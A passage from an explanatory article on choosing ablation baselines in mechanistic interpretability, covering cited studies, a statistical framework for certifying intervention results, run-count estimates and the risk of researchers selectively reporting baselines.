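Replacing A's contribution with its contribution on a random task prompt produces a mean squared change of 2 in the output. Half of this, 1, is the output variance due to A's variation across these prompts. The test keeps A's constant of 10, so it doesn't show whether the model needs that constant.

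Each item can change the conclusion. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) gives an example for positions, although it removes parts of the input rather than components.

The model in that study uses a 32-frame ultrasound video to estimate how well a heart ventricle pumps. Removing the ventricle from the two expert-annotated frames affected the estimate no more than removing a control region (0.0173 versus 0.0182). That result alone would suggest that the model ignored the ventricle, but removing the ventricle from the whole video showed that the model used it.

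Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with a circuit for completing Python documentation. Its discoverers had specified a token position for each connection but tested the circuit without distinguishing positions. In that test, the circuit got 58% of answers right, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues kept each connection only at its specified position, the score dropped dramatically. They argue that one method is correct in this respect, because the test should match the circuit the researcher describes.

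### Interventions as a population

A statistical framework makes the baseline a formal part of the claim. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result of an intervention experiment as

θ = average of Y(x, i), over x drawn from D and i drawn from Π.

Here D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. An intervention i can specify both the replacement and which components receive it. A researcher has to say which population of interventions θ describes, just as a pollster has to say whether a percentage refers to all adults or only to voters.

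Asiaee tested smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version cut a 512-unit layer to 256 units, either by keeping only some units or by combining them. For each version, Asiaee replaced some activations with those from another image, made the corresponding replacements in the original network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same prediction. The table shows how often the predictions matched when each unit had a 10% or 50% chance of being replaced.

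| How the smaller version was made | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

When the chance was 10%, Asiaee could conclude with 95% confidence that all three versions agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. When it was 50%, none came close. The claim that the smaller network matches the original under intervention is therefore true of the first population of interventions but not the second.

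Including the choice of components in Π also helps with a problem that a commenter raised about *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Someone searching a large network can find sets of important components whose effects cancel, so that zeroing the whole set leaves the answer intact. For example, if components P and R always contribute 1 and −1, zeroing both changes nothing. The commenter recommends random ablation. If the researcher zeroes P and R independently, each with probability one half, exactly one is missing in half the runs, and the average squared change is 0.5.

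The framework also gives a margin of error that remains valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing. The researcher can also test likely failures more often without changing the claim. If an intervention makes up 1% of Π but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one tenth.

None of this determines which Π is right. Asiaee acknowledges that the framework certifies an estimate for a chosen score and distribution, but does not certify that the score captures the mechanism of interest. The framework also requires scores between 0 and 1, so when measuring how much of a model's behaviour a circuit recovers, Asiaee counts anything above 100% as 100%. Recoveries of 50% and 150% then average 75%, and a circuit that always exceeds the full model gets a perfect score. This clipping would have hidden the scores above 100% in the re-test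 of the indirect object circuit.

### One baseline or several

Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, such as weak and strong ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly repeated its main experiments with a second baseline.

The number of runs needed depends on how many components the researcher tests. By the simplest of Asiaee's formulas, estimating one score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. Estimating scores for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within that margin, takes 1,732 runs per head, or about 250,000 in total. With three baselines, the total rises to about 840,000. Methods that exploit consistent results can need far fewer runs. For one circuit of 13 heads, such a method needed 102 tests to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

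Trying several baselines also allows selective reporting. A researcher who wants component A to look more important than B can try zero, mean and resample ablation, then publish only the zero-ablation result. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons don't prevent this, because they guard against results that look good by chance. A's score of 101 isn't due to chance, and more data would confirm it. A better safeguard is to state the question and the main baseline before running the experiment, then report every baseline tried.

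The most useful additional baselines are those the question leaves open. Someone asking how A varies within a task could change the donors or the mix of prompts, and would find, for example, that A's resample score falls from 2 to 1.5 when 9 becomes three times as common as 11. A zero ablation would neither support nor undermine the answer, because its score mostly reflects A's constant.
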